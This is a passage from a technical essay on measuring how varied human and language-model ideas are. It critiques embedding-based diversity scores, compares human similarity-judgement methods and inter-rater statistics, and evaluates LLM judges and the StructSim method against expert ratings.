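where $z_i$ is the embedding of text $i$ and $N$ the number of texts. This is the mean pairwise distance again. Since encoders respond to vocabulary and syntax as well as meaning, dispersion mixes style and content in unknown proportions, and a narrow style can pass for a narrow range of ideas.

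They propose two ways to separate style from content. One is to measure dispersion for sentences, then paragraphs, then whole texts. Style should already be present in single sentences, so they attribute any change in dispersion at larger scales to content. This assumes that style has the same effect at every scale, which is doubtful because some stylistic habits, such as opening with the weather and closing with a lesson, don't show up in most single sentences.

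In the other, more direct test, which they borrowed from Padmakumar and He, a language model rewrites every text as a list of key points, and the researchers embed the lists. The lists all share the model's style, so the remaining differences should come from content. The students had GPT-4o do this for 100 stories from a Reddit forum and for versions in which a model had read the first half of each story and written the rest. The key points of the original stories and the model-completed versions were equally dispersed. Counting clusters of key points didn't help because the number varied greatly with the clustering program's settings.

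The full texts in this collection had also shown no difference between people and models, so the rewriting had no gap to remove and the result doesn't support the objection. The gap was in the other collection, where people and models answered the same short prompts. The human stories there also varied much more in style, with an index of stylistic variance of 2.11 for people and between 0.34 and 0.50 for the models. Rewriting those stories as key points would have tested the objection properly, but the students ran that experiment only on the first collection.

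Another, simpler reason the half-finished stories produced no gap is that each continuation began from a different human opening, so comparing two of them is like comparing answers to two different prompts. The students conclude that a little context makes homogenization disappear, then soften this to say that it becomes too small for their measures to detect. According to a note on the paper, the work is provocative and its results reveal more about flaws in similarity measures than about homogenization. The softer conclusion is the better one, because the students' work gives good reason to distrust dispersion as a measure of ideas but little reason to think that models give varied answers to the same question.

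### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known claim that they do not comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the broadcaster KQED. The team collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 for testing, ranging from a metaphor about time to a motto for a social media page. They sent each request 50 times to more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, and embedded the answers with text-embedding-3-small.

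The researchers first compared each model's answers to the same request. For the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across the full list of models, which includes many small ones, the figure was about 70%. Small models often varied more. The smallest Qwen2 model exceeded 0.8 on 20 requests, while the much larger qwen-max did so on 92. However, the researchers did not measure quality, and a weak model's answers can vary because it loses track of the request. As a baseline, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

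They then compared answers from different models, whose average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", and models from different companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. In another test, the team pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average.

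Rewording the requests reduced similarity only slightly. With 42 models and 30 requests, answers to one wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to a paraphrase of it. Answers to more open-ended requests were also only slightly less similar. The average was 0.80 for requests that at least one annotator thought could have more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

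In the most quoted result, the team plotted the embeddings of the metaphors about time in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They also tried min-p, a sampling rule that discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one, at a temperature of 2.0. Similarity remained high, and they concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

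### Which claims survive

Schaeffer and colleagues re-evaluated these results using answers that Jiang's team shared from 43 of the original models. They mainly object to the baseline, because answers to unrelated requests are so different that any writer who stays on topic will look repetitive by comparison. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief".

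They identified such pairs in two ways. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by embedding, and they paired answers from different groups. This is somewhat circular, since embeddings both define the groups and supply the scores. So for 15 requests, the model Claude Fable 5 read the answers and labelled the core idea of each, without using embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
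|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different idea (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different group (embeddings) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model (Jiang and colleagues, min-p) | – | 81% | 61% |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is very unusual between answers to unrelated requests, but fairly common between answers that give different ideas for the same request. In a test against the labels, cosine similarity was higher for a pair of answers that share an idea than for a pair that do not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

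The evidence still supports a weaker form of the finding that models repeat themselves. On 15 mostly newer models and 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original study. Pairs in the original study also exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as different-idea pairs do. That ratio is approximate because Jiang and colleagues describe the min-p figures as shares of pairs in the text but as averages per request in the caption. The ratio also does not measure how much more repetitive models are than people, since a pool of human ideas would contain repeats too and show part of the same excess. However, the models' shared style may have raised the scores of the different-idea pairs, and a baseline without that style would then make the excess larger.

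The original answers do not form two clusters. Claude Fable 5 labelled 2,150 of them by what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2%, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these answers in two dimensions, the plot kept less than a fifth of the variation in the embeddings, so such plots can easily mislead. The correction makes the answers look even more concentrated, with one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. It also shows, without relying on cosine similarity, that 43 models converged on one idea. However, the example is unusually favourable to the original claim, because time had the most similar answers within each model of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

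The evidence that models in general converge is less clear. The lowest cross-model averages, around 0.71, are no higher than the typical score for two different ideas. The count of eight models among the 50 closest answers is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people answering independently. If each model's answers were closest to its own other answers, the count would be 1. If similarity did not depend on which model wrote an answer, the 50 would be like a random draw, which would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time and so include $25\times0.875$, or about 22, of the models.

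The call to fix the problem in training has little support. Min-p's failure would be informative only if min-p normally increased diversity, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that its developers' own human ratings show no such benefit. They also found that rewording the request changed the scores considerably. When the request told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread across rose from 13.8 to 44.8.

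The ideas changed much less than the embeddings did. Among answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same diversity, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers the model could not classify roughly doubled, so the count may have missed some new ideas. Even so, a user who looked only at the embeddings would have reported a much larger gain in diversity.

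Neither team has a usable set of human answers, so the broadest claim, that models threaten the variety of human thought, remains untested here. A large group of people might well overuse "time is a river" too, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors.

### Checking a score before relying on it

Most of these problems are cheap to test for. A user can start by calibrating the encoder on the question at hand. This means taking a few ideas from the pool, writing several paraphrases of each in deliberately different words, and recording the average similarity between versions of one idea, $s_{\text{same}}$. The average for pairs that a careful reader considers different, $s_{\text{diff}}$, gives the other end of the scale. If a share $p$ of the pairs in the pool express the same idea, the pool's average similarity $\bar{s}$ should be about $p\,s_{\text{same}}+(1-p)\,s_{\text{diff}}$, and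 therefore

$$p\approx\frac{\bar{s}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If paraphrases have an average similarity of 0.9 ($s_{\text{same}}$) and different ideas have an average of 0.7 ($s_{\text{diff}}$), then in a pool that averages 0.8, about half the pairs express the same idea. If $s_{\text{same}}$ is no higher than $s_{\text{diff}}$, as in the fruit and kettlebell examples, the encoder is unsuitable for the question.

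The estimate of $p$ is rough, and even an exact value would not show how the answers are distributed across ideas. In a large pool, two equally common ideas give a $p$ of one half. One idea that accounts for 71% of the answers gives about the same $p$ if every other answer is unique, since $0.71^2$ is about 0.5. An average cannot settle which of these patterns is present, which is what Jiang's and Schaeffer's teams disagreed about in the time metaphors.

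Showing that AI reduces diversity also requires human answers to the same question, written under the same instructions and at a similar length. Such answers have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with online workers because they suspected models had written most of the answers. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, which cut the sample from 121 participants to 99. That check wouldn't catch someone using a chatbot on a phone, so answers written under supervision or collected before chatbots became common are safer.

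Running several encoders shows whether a ranking depends on one of them. A style encoder is worth including because, if a gap is large for style and small for meaning, any score that mixes the two may be misleading. Agreement between encoders is limited evidence, since they can share a fault. Schaeffer and colleagues used encoders from two companies, and both showed higher diversity with the poet prompt, but the labels showed no clear increase in the number of ideas.

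Rewriting every idea in one style before embedding addresses the shared fault directly. A single model, without knowing who wrote what, can reduce each proposal to a sentence of fixed length that states what it does and why that should work. The six canteen suggestions would become something like two each of "make diners pay for waste", "give surplus food away" and "cook only what diners have ordered". If the model were told to keep the technology, it would leave the app in suggestions 1 and 3 and bring back the false match. The model can also turn an unusual human idea into a familiar one, which would understate a real difference between people and models. To catch this, someone should try to match a sample of the rewritten sentences to their originals. If they keep confusing proposals that work differently, the rewriting has removed ideas along with the style.

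## Using human judgement as the standard

Researchers need to know which canteen suggestions share a mechanism before they can tell whether a word count or an encoder measured their similarity incorrectly. Human judgement is the best available standard for this, but people's answers depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question and whom they ask.

Asking raters to judge "similarity" is too vague. O'Toole and Keane (2013), in *Cognitive residues of similarity*, point out that people comparing two everyday objects might consider their appearance, their function or where they are usually found. A rater could likewise call canteen suggestions 1 and 3 very similar because of the shared app, or quite different because of their mechanisms. It is better to specify the level of comparison by asking, for example, "Do these two ideas reduce waste in the same way, whatever equipment they use?"

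### Four ways to collect judgements

| Method | Instruction | Judgements per rater for 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rating pairs | Rate how similar these two ideas are, from 1 to 9 | 4,950 |
| Choosing the closer of two | Which of these two ideas works more like the first one? | 485,100 possible, but a sample will do |
| Sorting | Put ideas that work in the same way into one group | 100 placements |
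| Rating a whole pool | Rate how varied this set is, from 1 to 5 | one, in principle |

A pool of $n$ ideas contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950. At 20 seconds a pair, one rater would need 27.5 hours, and doubling the pool would roughly quadruple the work. Researchers therefore usually have only a few of the pairs rated. McTeague, Duffy and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into Design Concept Similarity Judgements*, gave 11 people 40 pairs of product sketches, some of them for reducing food waste at home. The raters scored the similarity of each pair from 1 to 9, ignoring how the sketches were drawn, and explained each score. Some pairs shared a need, a function and a means of fulfilling it, others shared only some of these, and some shared none. The results suggested that ratings may depend on how much a pair has in common. If so, a middling score doesn't show which features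 the two ideas share.

Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. *VICE* (2022), a paper on modelling similarity judgements, gives this as a reason to have people choose among items instead of scoring them.

Asking people which of two ideas is closer to a third avoids the need for a rating scale, but the number of possible questions grows quickly. In *From Concept to Manufacturing* (2023), ten milk frother designs produced 360 questions, because each design could be the reference for 36 pairs of the others. One hundred ideas would produce 485,100. A sample of the questions can be enough. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) collected 3,600 judgements about 30 words, for which 12,180 questions were possible. The researchers used 90% of the judgements to place the words on a three-dimensional map, with similar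 words close together. The map correctly predicted 75% of the remaining judgements, the same rate at which people agreed with each other. Ideas are more complicated than single words and may need a larger sample.

The typical problem with this kind of question is that it forces a choice. A rater asked whether suggestion 4 or 6 is closer to suggestion 1 will pick one, even though neither charges diners, so the question needs a "neither" option. *VICE* suggests that the reference idea can also steer attention towards particular features. An alternative is to show three ideas and ask the rater to pick the odd one out, which requires comparing all three pairs.

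Sorting is much faster, and it directly gives the number of approaches and the share of ideas in each. But it can't record partial similarity, because two ideas are either in the same group or not. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) cites a comparison using 40 sounds in which pair ratings were more accurate than sorting but less efficient. Some ideas also belong in several groups. McTeague and colleagues sorted food-waste concepts to prepare their pairs, and 16 of the 77 usable ones fitted more than one category. Raters can instead arrange ideas on a surface, with similar ones closer together, which is still quick and allows for partial similarity.

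Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people struggled to judge more than ten responses at once. This makes it hard to rate a large pool as a whole, even though that seems to take the least work. Splitting 100 ideas into ten sets of ten would show raters only 450 of the 4,950 pairs together, so they could miss most of the repetition. The pilot raters also gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets. Tevet and Berant therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first, and then told them to ignore quality when judging diversity. They also had each worker write a response before rating, to make sure the worker had read the prompt.

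In their experiments, rating the set directly worked better than rating every pair and averaging. Asking separately about form and content was not effective. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) nevertheless asks separate questions about style and ideas when raters compare two sets of three responses. It also tells raters to choose the other set if one is too poor to judge. This ensures a usable answer for every comparison, but it means the diversity score partly reflects quality.

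### What disagreement between raters means

Two raters who call most pairs "different" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected if each had handed out the same number of "same" and "different" verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

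Suppose one rater compares the six canteen suggestions by mechanism and another by implementation. The first rates three of the 15 pairs as the same (1 and 2, 3 and 6, 4 and 5), and the second rates two as the same (1 and 3, 4 and 5). They agree on 12 pairs, or 80%, but they would agree on 72% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29 even though neither rater has made a mistake.

Low agreement can therefore mean that raters are careless or uncertain, or that careful raters are working at different levels. Repeating some questions helps to tell these apart. If people contradict their own earlier answers, the problem is noise, and more judgements will average it out. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, more judgements won't help, and the researchers need a narrower instruction or a separate score for each level. Averaging the two canteen raters' scores would make idea 1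 half-similar to both idea 2 and idea 3, which neither rater believes. *VICE* makes the related point that pooling is easiest to justify if everyone shares the same mental picture of the items.

For numerical ratings, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the ideas and not from the raters. The figure may refer to one rater or to the average of several, and the difference is large. If a single rater's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

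$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

In Yang and colleagues' test of StructSim, the engineers' novelty ratings had an inter-rater reliability of 0.876 when averaged across three raters, which corresponds to about 0.70 for a single rater.

### Experts and novices

High agreement can also mislead, since a panel could agree perfectly that suggestions 1 and 3 belong together because both are apps. People who know little about a subject tend to match things this way. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* describes the best-known evidence, a set of experiments by Chi and colleagues in which undergraduates and experts (physicists and advanced doctoral students) sorted physics problems. The experts grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, while the undergraduates grouped them by features mentioned in the problem, such as rotation.

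Researchers have found similar differences in chemistry and biology, according to *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models*. Yang and colleagues cite design studies in which experts paid more attention than novices did to function and the relations between parts.

People can learn to sort by structure, but the sorting then takes them longer. In an experiment in *A framework of generating explanation for conceptual understanding*, most participants first sorted physics problems by surface features and finished within ten minutes. One group then studied explanations designed to improve their understanding of the physics. Many of them switched to sorting by principle, which took them 25 to 35 minutes. Many in the control group still sorted by surface features, again in under ten minutes.

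This is a reason to distrust online workers' quick judgements of technical ideas, though anyone can understand the canteen suggestions. But experts who sort physics exercises the same way may still disagree about open-ended proposals, because an exercise usually has a known governing principle, while a proposal may have several plausible descriptions of how it works.

### Testing automatic measures against experts

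Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025), in *IDEAlign*, used expert judgements to test most of the automatic measures described so far. They wanted to know whether language models notice the same things as teachers when they interpret pupils' work. Experts saw three comments on the same piece of work and picked the one least like the other two. The similarity of comments A and B is then

$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\text{times neither A nor B was the odd one out}}{\text{times A and B appeared together}}.$$

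If A and B appear together ten times and experts pick the third comment seven times, the score is 0.7. Random picking would give about 0.33, so a score of 0.3 does not indicate partial similarity.

The first dataset concerned mathematical reasoning. Eleven mathematics teachers read transcripts of four lessons for pupils in grades 6 to 8, marked revealing remarks and explained what these showed about the pupils' understanding. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same. Ten other mathematics educators then made 640 odd-one-out judgements. For the second dataset, 32 English teachers and four models gave feedback on 18 school essays. Seven English teachers made 458 judgements, with instructions to compare the changes each commenter recommended and disregard tone and style.

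The comments averaged about 140 words. Each expert worked for three to four hours at $50 an hour, which works out to roughly three minutes per judgement. At that pace, comparing every pair in a pool of 100 would take one expert nearly 250 hours and cost over $12,000. Each pair should take somewhat less time, though, because the experts were reading three comments per judgement.

Nam and colleagues ranked the pairs by how similar experts judged them to be and checked how well each automatic measure reproduced the ranking. They tested word overlap, 16 embedding models, and topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together and describe each text by its mixture of these groups.

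| Rank correlation with experts | Essay feedback | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Experts' own judgements, resampled | 0.91 | 0.81 |

No embedding model's correlation with human judgement exceeded 0.2 on the mathematical comments, where even word overlap did better. MiniLM's results show that validating a measure on one task and using it on another is risky. Topic models were sensitive to their settings, with correlations for a single method ranging from 0.13 to 0.52.

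Style accounts for some of the embeddings' errors in judging similarity. Nam and colleagues took two comments that had scored as unusually dissimilar and made them more formal without changing their content. Similarity scores rose by between 17% and 82% across five embedding models, but by only 5% for GPT-4.1, and they fell by 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Two comments are a small sample, but the direction of the change fits other evidence that embeddings mix style with ideas.

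The LLM judges did best when they had the same task as the experts. On essay feedback, GPT-4.1's correlation with the experts was 0.47 when it labelled pairs as similar or not, 0.56 when it scored them from 0 to 1, and 0.62 when it picked the odd one out, as the experts had. Telling the judges about the lesson or the essay topic lowered their agreement with the experts in five of eight comparisons, although the human raters had found such context useful. In the version published in March 2026, which uses a different measure of agreement, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) report that the LLM judges outperformed the other methods by 11 to 18% but still fell short of the experts.

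The size of that shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 0.91 and 0.81 come from resampling the experts' judgements, so they measure how stable the expert ranking is. Two separate panels might agree less, and the shortfall would then be smaller. Newer models have also surpassed the ones used as judges. The resampling is more useful for deciding how much data to collect. About 300 judgements gave a stable ranking for essay feedback, but mathematical reasoning needed at least 600, almost as many as the team had.

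Embeddings did better in *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024), where 30 expert designers sorted ideas into three grades of similarity to a reference idea. The most popular grade for each idea matched the distances between embeddings except in two cases, where the two closer grades were swapped. This test was easier because it needed only a coarse order and used the most popular answer, which hides how much the experts disagreed. The result still suggests that embeddings can identify an idea that is clearly different from the others, even if they cannot reliably rank closer ones.

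### Why creativity ratings cannot measure diversity

Many studies already have human ratings of how creative or original each text is. These ratings don't measure diversity, because someone who reads one proposal cannot know how many others in the pool repeat it.

To judge an idea's originality, a rater has to compare it with something else, often ideas from memory. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), 72 people with science or engineering degrees rated the originality of students' solutions to design problems, one solution at a time. About half first saw three example solutions with their scores. Those without examples used more comparative language when they explained their ratings, which the researchers think may reflect comparisons with remembered solutions. With examples, the originality ratings depended less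 on how far a solution was from everyday ideas, but they were not significantly more accurate. Their correlation with earlier expert scores was 0.47, compared with 0.44 without examples.

Raters who compare an idea with their own memory or with three examples can't tell how often it recurs in the pool. Suppose 100 people ask the same model how to cut canteen waste, and all of them submit a lottery that only diners with empty plates can enter. If 100 raters read one proposal each, every rater may give it 5 out of 5 for originality. The average score would then be perfect, even though every proposal uses the same mechanism. AI-assisted essays have received high creativity ratings, but they could still repeat one another a great deal.

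One person rating all 100 proposals would notice the repetition, but their ratings still wouldn't be a diversity score. The first lottery proposal might get a 5 and the last a 1 only because of the order in which the rater read them.

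## Classifying ideas by mechanism

Experts can sort a hundred proposals by how they work, but most studies can't afford to have them sort thousands. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the judgement. A language model can assign each idea to a category from a fixed list, decide whether two ideas are equivalent, or break ideas into parts for a program to compare.

### Labelling ideas from a fixed list

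Deng and colleagues built a list of this kind for their fitness product ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first labelled every idea freely, producing 49 labels for industry context, 106 for psychological need and 37 for product form. Claude then condensed these into 21 themes, which the researchers revised into 28 categories (nine contexts, nine needs and ten forms). Finally, GPT-4o gave every idea one category of each type. For example, it classified a portable dumbbell set for use on holiday as "Strength & Muscle", "Convenience & Access" and "Traditional Equipment".

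The team had to use judgement when revising the draft themes. They merged guidance with progress tracking because some products fitted both, and separated balance from flexibility because balance boards and stretching aids serve different goals. They added "Fun & Engagement" because no theme covered games. Each decision changed how many kinds of idea a pool could contain.

None of the three types of category corresponds exactly to mechanism. Product form is close to implementation, and psychological need is only a rough guide to how a product works. For example, an app that shames its users and one that pays them could both come under "Motivation & Discipline".

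Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, use two sets of labels that come closer to framing and mechanism. The first set describes the gap a research proposal identifies, such as a missing explanation or two unconnected literatures. The second describes how the work would fill it, for example by building a tool or combining existing methods. They drafted 11 labels for the first set and nine for the second from funding agencies' guidance, tried them on 150 papers and ended with seven in each.

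The labels had to suit both machine learning and the natural sciences, so the team removed any that applied to only one field. As a result, two proposals can have the same two labels but little else in common. For example, a plan to unify two theories of protein folding and a plan to combine two ways of training chatbots could both count as a synthesis of disconnected work.

### Asking whether two ideas are equivalent

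Comparing ideas in pairs requires a definition of equivalence rather than a list of categories. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which tests how varied models' answers are, treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as equivalent.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this definition and used 1,000 of them to train DeBERTa, a small language model, to predict the label. Its accuracy on the other 100 pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Both give an F1 score of 0.811, which combines the share of "equivalent" predictions that were right with the share of equivalent pairs that the model found. An F1 score of 0.811 is possible with 21 mistakes but not with 29, so 79% is probably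 correct.

To count ideas, the NoveltyBench procedure takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches or starts a new one. This saves many comparisons, but the result can depend on the random choices. Suppose the classifier's only mistake is to call canteen suggestions 1 and 3 equivalent. Linking every matching pair, as Jain's team did, then always gives two groups instead of the correct three. The NoveltyBench procedure, taking the suggestions in order, gives two groups in a sixth of runs and three in the rest. In a third of all runs, it gives three groups but sorts the suggestions incorrectly, putting 3 with 1 and 2 and leaving 6 on its own.

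A trained classifier may also fail on a new kind of task. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a separate classifier built for solutions to math problems because the NoveltyBench classifier covered only tasks without checkable answers. The new classifier was right on 89% of 200 held-out examples.

Adapting an LLM judge takes only a new prompt, but that prompt then defines what counts as a different idea. Under one prompt in the same paper, two responses differ if the second would give the reader "substantially new or different information". Canteen suggestions 1 and 2 could easily count as different by that standard.

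*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) shows how much the strictness of the definition matters. It measures how much help a model needs to guess the idea of a paper it has not seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions, and another model that knows the paper picks the answers. An answer counts for more bits the less likely the first model thought it was, and one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A "Directional" judge accepts a guess with the right research direction and type of contribution. An "Essence" judge also requires the central object of the research and its defining mechanism.

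For one paper, a model guessed that the idea was a shared library of skills for AI agents, with a language model checking the contributions. The Directional judge accepted this guess, but the Essence judge accepted it only after the model added a scheme that organised the skills by how they relate to each other. On the 74 papers where Claude Opus 5 passed the Essence judge, it needed an average of 56.8 bits to pass the Directional judge and 72.2 to pass the Essence judge. A pool of research ideas would likewise contain fewer distinct ideas by the Directional standard than by the Essence standard.

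A judge can also compare ideas on several levels at once. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. One model summarises each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Another, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares two summaries on each of these and then counts the ideas as the same overall only if both the problem and the approach match.

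In one example, a paper and a proposal both address the delay when a language model has to load the specialised parts of its network. The paper's method retrains the model to favour parts it has used recently, while the proposal's method predicts which parts the model will need and loads them early. The judge found that the two share a problem and motivation but differ in approach.

When the researchers compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar others in its field, the share with at least one match depended heavily on the level:

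| Level | Papers with a match, across four fields |
|---|---|
| Motivation | 29–43% |
| Problem | 19–28% |
| Approach | 4–7% |
| Research plan | 3–7% |

Three annotators checked the judge on 40 pairs. It agreed with their majority on 87.5% of pairs for problem, 87.5% for approach, and only 70% for motivation. The judge had called exactly half the pairs the same on problem and exactly half the same on motivation, so chance agreement is 50% for each, and kappa is 0.75 for problem and 0.40 for motivation. Agreement between five runs of the judge on the same pairs ranged from 77% to 90%, depending on the level.

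The check is weaker for approaches than it looks, because matches are rare outside the specially balanced sample. Suppose a judge labels ten pairs in 1,000 as the same and wrongly rejects 1% of the other 990. It then misses about as many matches as it finds, and checking some 20 rejected pairs would usually not reveal this. Most pairs also never reach the judge. A program picks the five candidates by shared words and MiniLM embeddings, so it may leave out proposals that describe the same mechanism in very different language.

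### How StructSim compares ideas

StructSim, the method from Yang and colleagues, runs a language model once on each idea, and a program then compares the ideas. A pool of 100 ideas takes 100 model calls, whereas having the model judge every pair would take 4,950.

GPT-5.5 first splits each idea into parts. One of the team's example ideas is to clean laundry by vibrating tiny bubbles with ultrasound until the dirt comes off, then dry it with blown air. Cleaning is the core part and drying is a supporting part. The model describes the parts in three layers: purpose (dislodge dirt), mechanism (vibration) and implementation (the ultrasound and the bubbles). It also marks one purpose and one mechanism as the core of the whole idea.

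Next, the program embeds each item separately and groups similar items within a layer into clusters, which the researchers call concepts. This step still uses embeddings, but to compare short phrases of the same kind instead of whole ideas. The cut-off for grouping is the distance that 5% of pairs in the layer fall below.

That cut-off adapts to the pool, which is a drawback when measuring diversity. In a pool with only two equally common mechanisms, about half the pairs should match, so a 5% cut-off may split each mechanism into several concepts. Anyone comparing two pools should therefore build one set of concepts from both.

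Some items fall between concepts. The program gives each item weights for its three nearest concepts, such as 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and compares items by the cosine similarity of their weights. Within each layer, it finds the closest item in idea $j$ for each item $x$ in idea $i$, records their similarity as $m_j(x)$, and takes a weighted average:

$$A_{i\to j}=\frac{\sum_{x\in i} w_x\,m_j(x)}{\sum_{x\in i} w_x},$$

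where $w_x$ is 1.25 for a core item and 1 for any other. It then repeats this from $j$ to $i$, and the mean of the two averages is the similarity of the ideas in that layer. The overall similarity is

$$S=0.2\,S_{\text{purpose}}+0.4\,S_{\text{mechanism}}+0.3\,S_{\text{implementation}}+0.1\,S_{\text{links}}.$$

The last term compares the links between layers, such as which mechanism serves which purpose, and gives rare links more weight.

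A rough calculation using the first three canteen suggestions illustrates the formula. It assumes that items match either completely or not at all, and it ignores the rarity of links.

| | Suggestion 1 | Suggestion 2 | Suggestion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core purpose | discourage leftovers | discourage leftovers | feed people in need |
| Core mechanism | charge for waste | charge for waste | give surplus away |
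| Implementation | tray-weighing app | flat fine | tray-weighing app |

Suggestions 1 and 2 share a purpose, a mechanism and one of three links, so they score 0.63. Suggestions 1 and 3 share only the app, so they score 0.30. This is the right order for counting mechanisms, and the reverse of the order from word overlap.

But GPT-5.5 might reasonably list weighing as a supporting part of suggestions 1 and 3, with its own purpose (find out how much food is left) and its own mechanism (weight shows the amount). The two apps would then share something in every layer and score 0.60, while the two charges would drop to 0.49. The core weight of 1.25 is too small to prevent this, because it gives the core mechanism only 56% of the total weight when there are two mechanisms. The core weight would have to exceed about 2.1 for the charges to score higher than the apps again.

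For a whole set of ideas, StructSim measures how many concepts the set covers:

$$D=\sum_l\beta_l\sum_c\max_i\,\min(1,p_{l,i,c})+\beta_e\sum_e\max_i\,\min(1,m_{i,e}),$$

where $p_{l,i,c}$ is how strongly idea $i$ covers concept $c$ in layer $l$, and $m_{i,e}$ is how strongly it covers link $e$. The weight $\beta$ is 1 for each layer and 0.5 for links. Only the strongest coverage of a concept counts, so if three ideas cover it at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, it adds 0.8.

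In the canteen example, a set that starts with suggestion 1 gains 1.5 from suggestion 2 (a new implementation and a new link) and 3 from suggestion 3 (a new purpose, a new mechanism and two links). These gains are the same whether or not the model lists weighing separately, so the coverage score is more robust here than the pairwise one. But it ignores how evenly ideas are spread, and a proposal with many parts can add more to the score than a simple one with an original mechanism.

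### Testing StructSim against engineers

Yang and colleagues tested the method on four design problems: an exercise device for travellers, a way to prevent accidents from texting while walking, a measuring cup for blind people and a device that saves energy at home. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 ideas for each. Twelve people with engineering experience took part, three per problem.

In the first experiment, 40 of the 100 ideas served as the existing pool. StructSim chose ten of the other 60 by how much each would add to the coverage score. An embedding method repeatedly chose the idea farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already in the set. The engineers read and grouped the 40 existing ideas, then rated how novel each chosen idea was compared with those 40, from 1 to 5. Excluding ideas that both methods chose, StructSim's choices averaged 3.37 and the embedding method's averaged 2.12. The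 difference is large, but the experiment had no random selection of ten, so it is unclear whether StructSim did well, the embedding method did badly, or both.

The second experiment used triples, each with a source idea and two variants written by Claude Opus 4.8. The variants kept or changed the core mechanism, the implementation or the supporting parts, and the engineers chose the variant more similar to the source. On the 233 triples where a majority chose one of the variants, StructSim matched the majority choice 87.1% of the time. The best embedding baseline, which added GPT-5.5's short description of how each idea works to the original text, matched it 56.2% of the time. The paper reports this as a 31% improvement, but the gain is 31 percentage points, or 55% in relative terms.

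The breakdown below covers the 212 triples where most of the engineers also agreed with the intended answer. The last column follows from the instructions about wording that Claude Opus 4.8 received.

| What the intended answer keeps | What the other variant keeps | Triples | StructSim | Best embedding | Wording favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Supporting parts | 33 | 97% | 79% | intended answer |
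| Mechanism | Implementation | 31 | 94% | 81% | intended answer |
| Mechanism and supporting parts | Mechanism | 37 | 81% | 14% | other variant |
| Mechanism and implementation | Mechanism | 35 | 69% | 14% | other variant |
| Mechanism | Neither mechanism nor implementation | 36 | 92% | 97% | neither |
| Mechanism and implementation | Neither | 40 | 85% | 60% | other variant |

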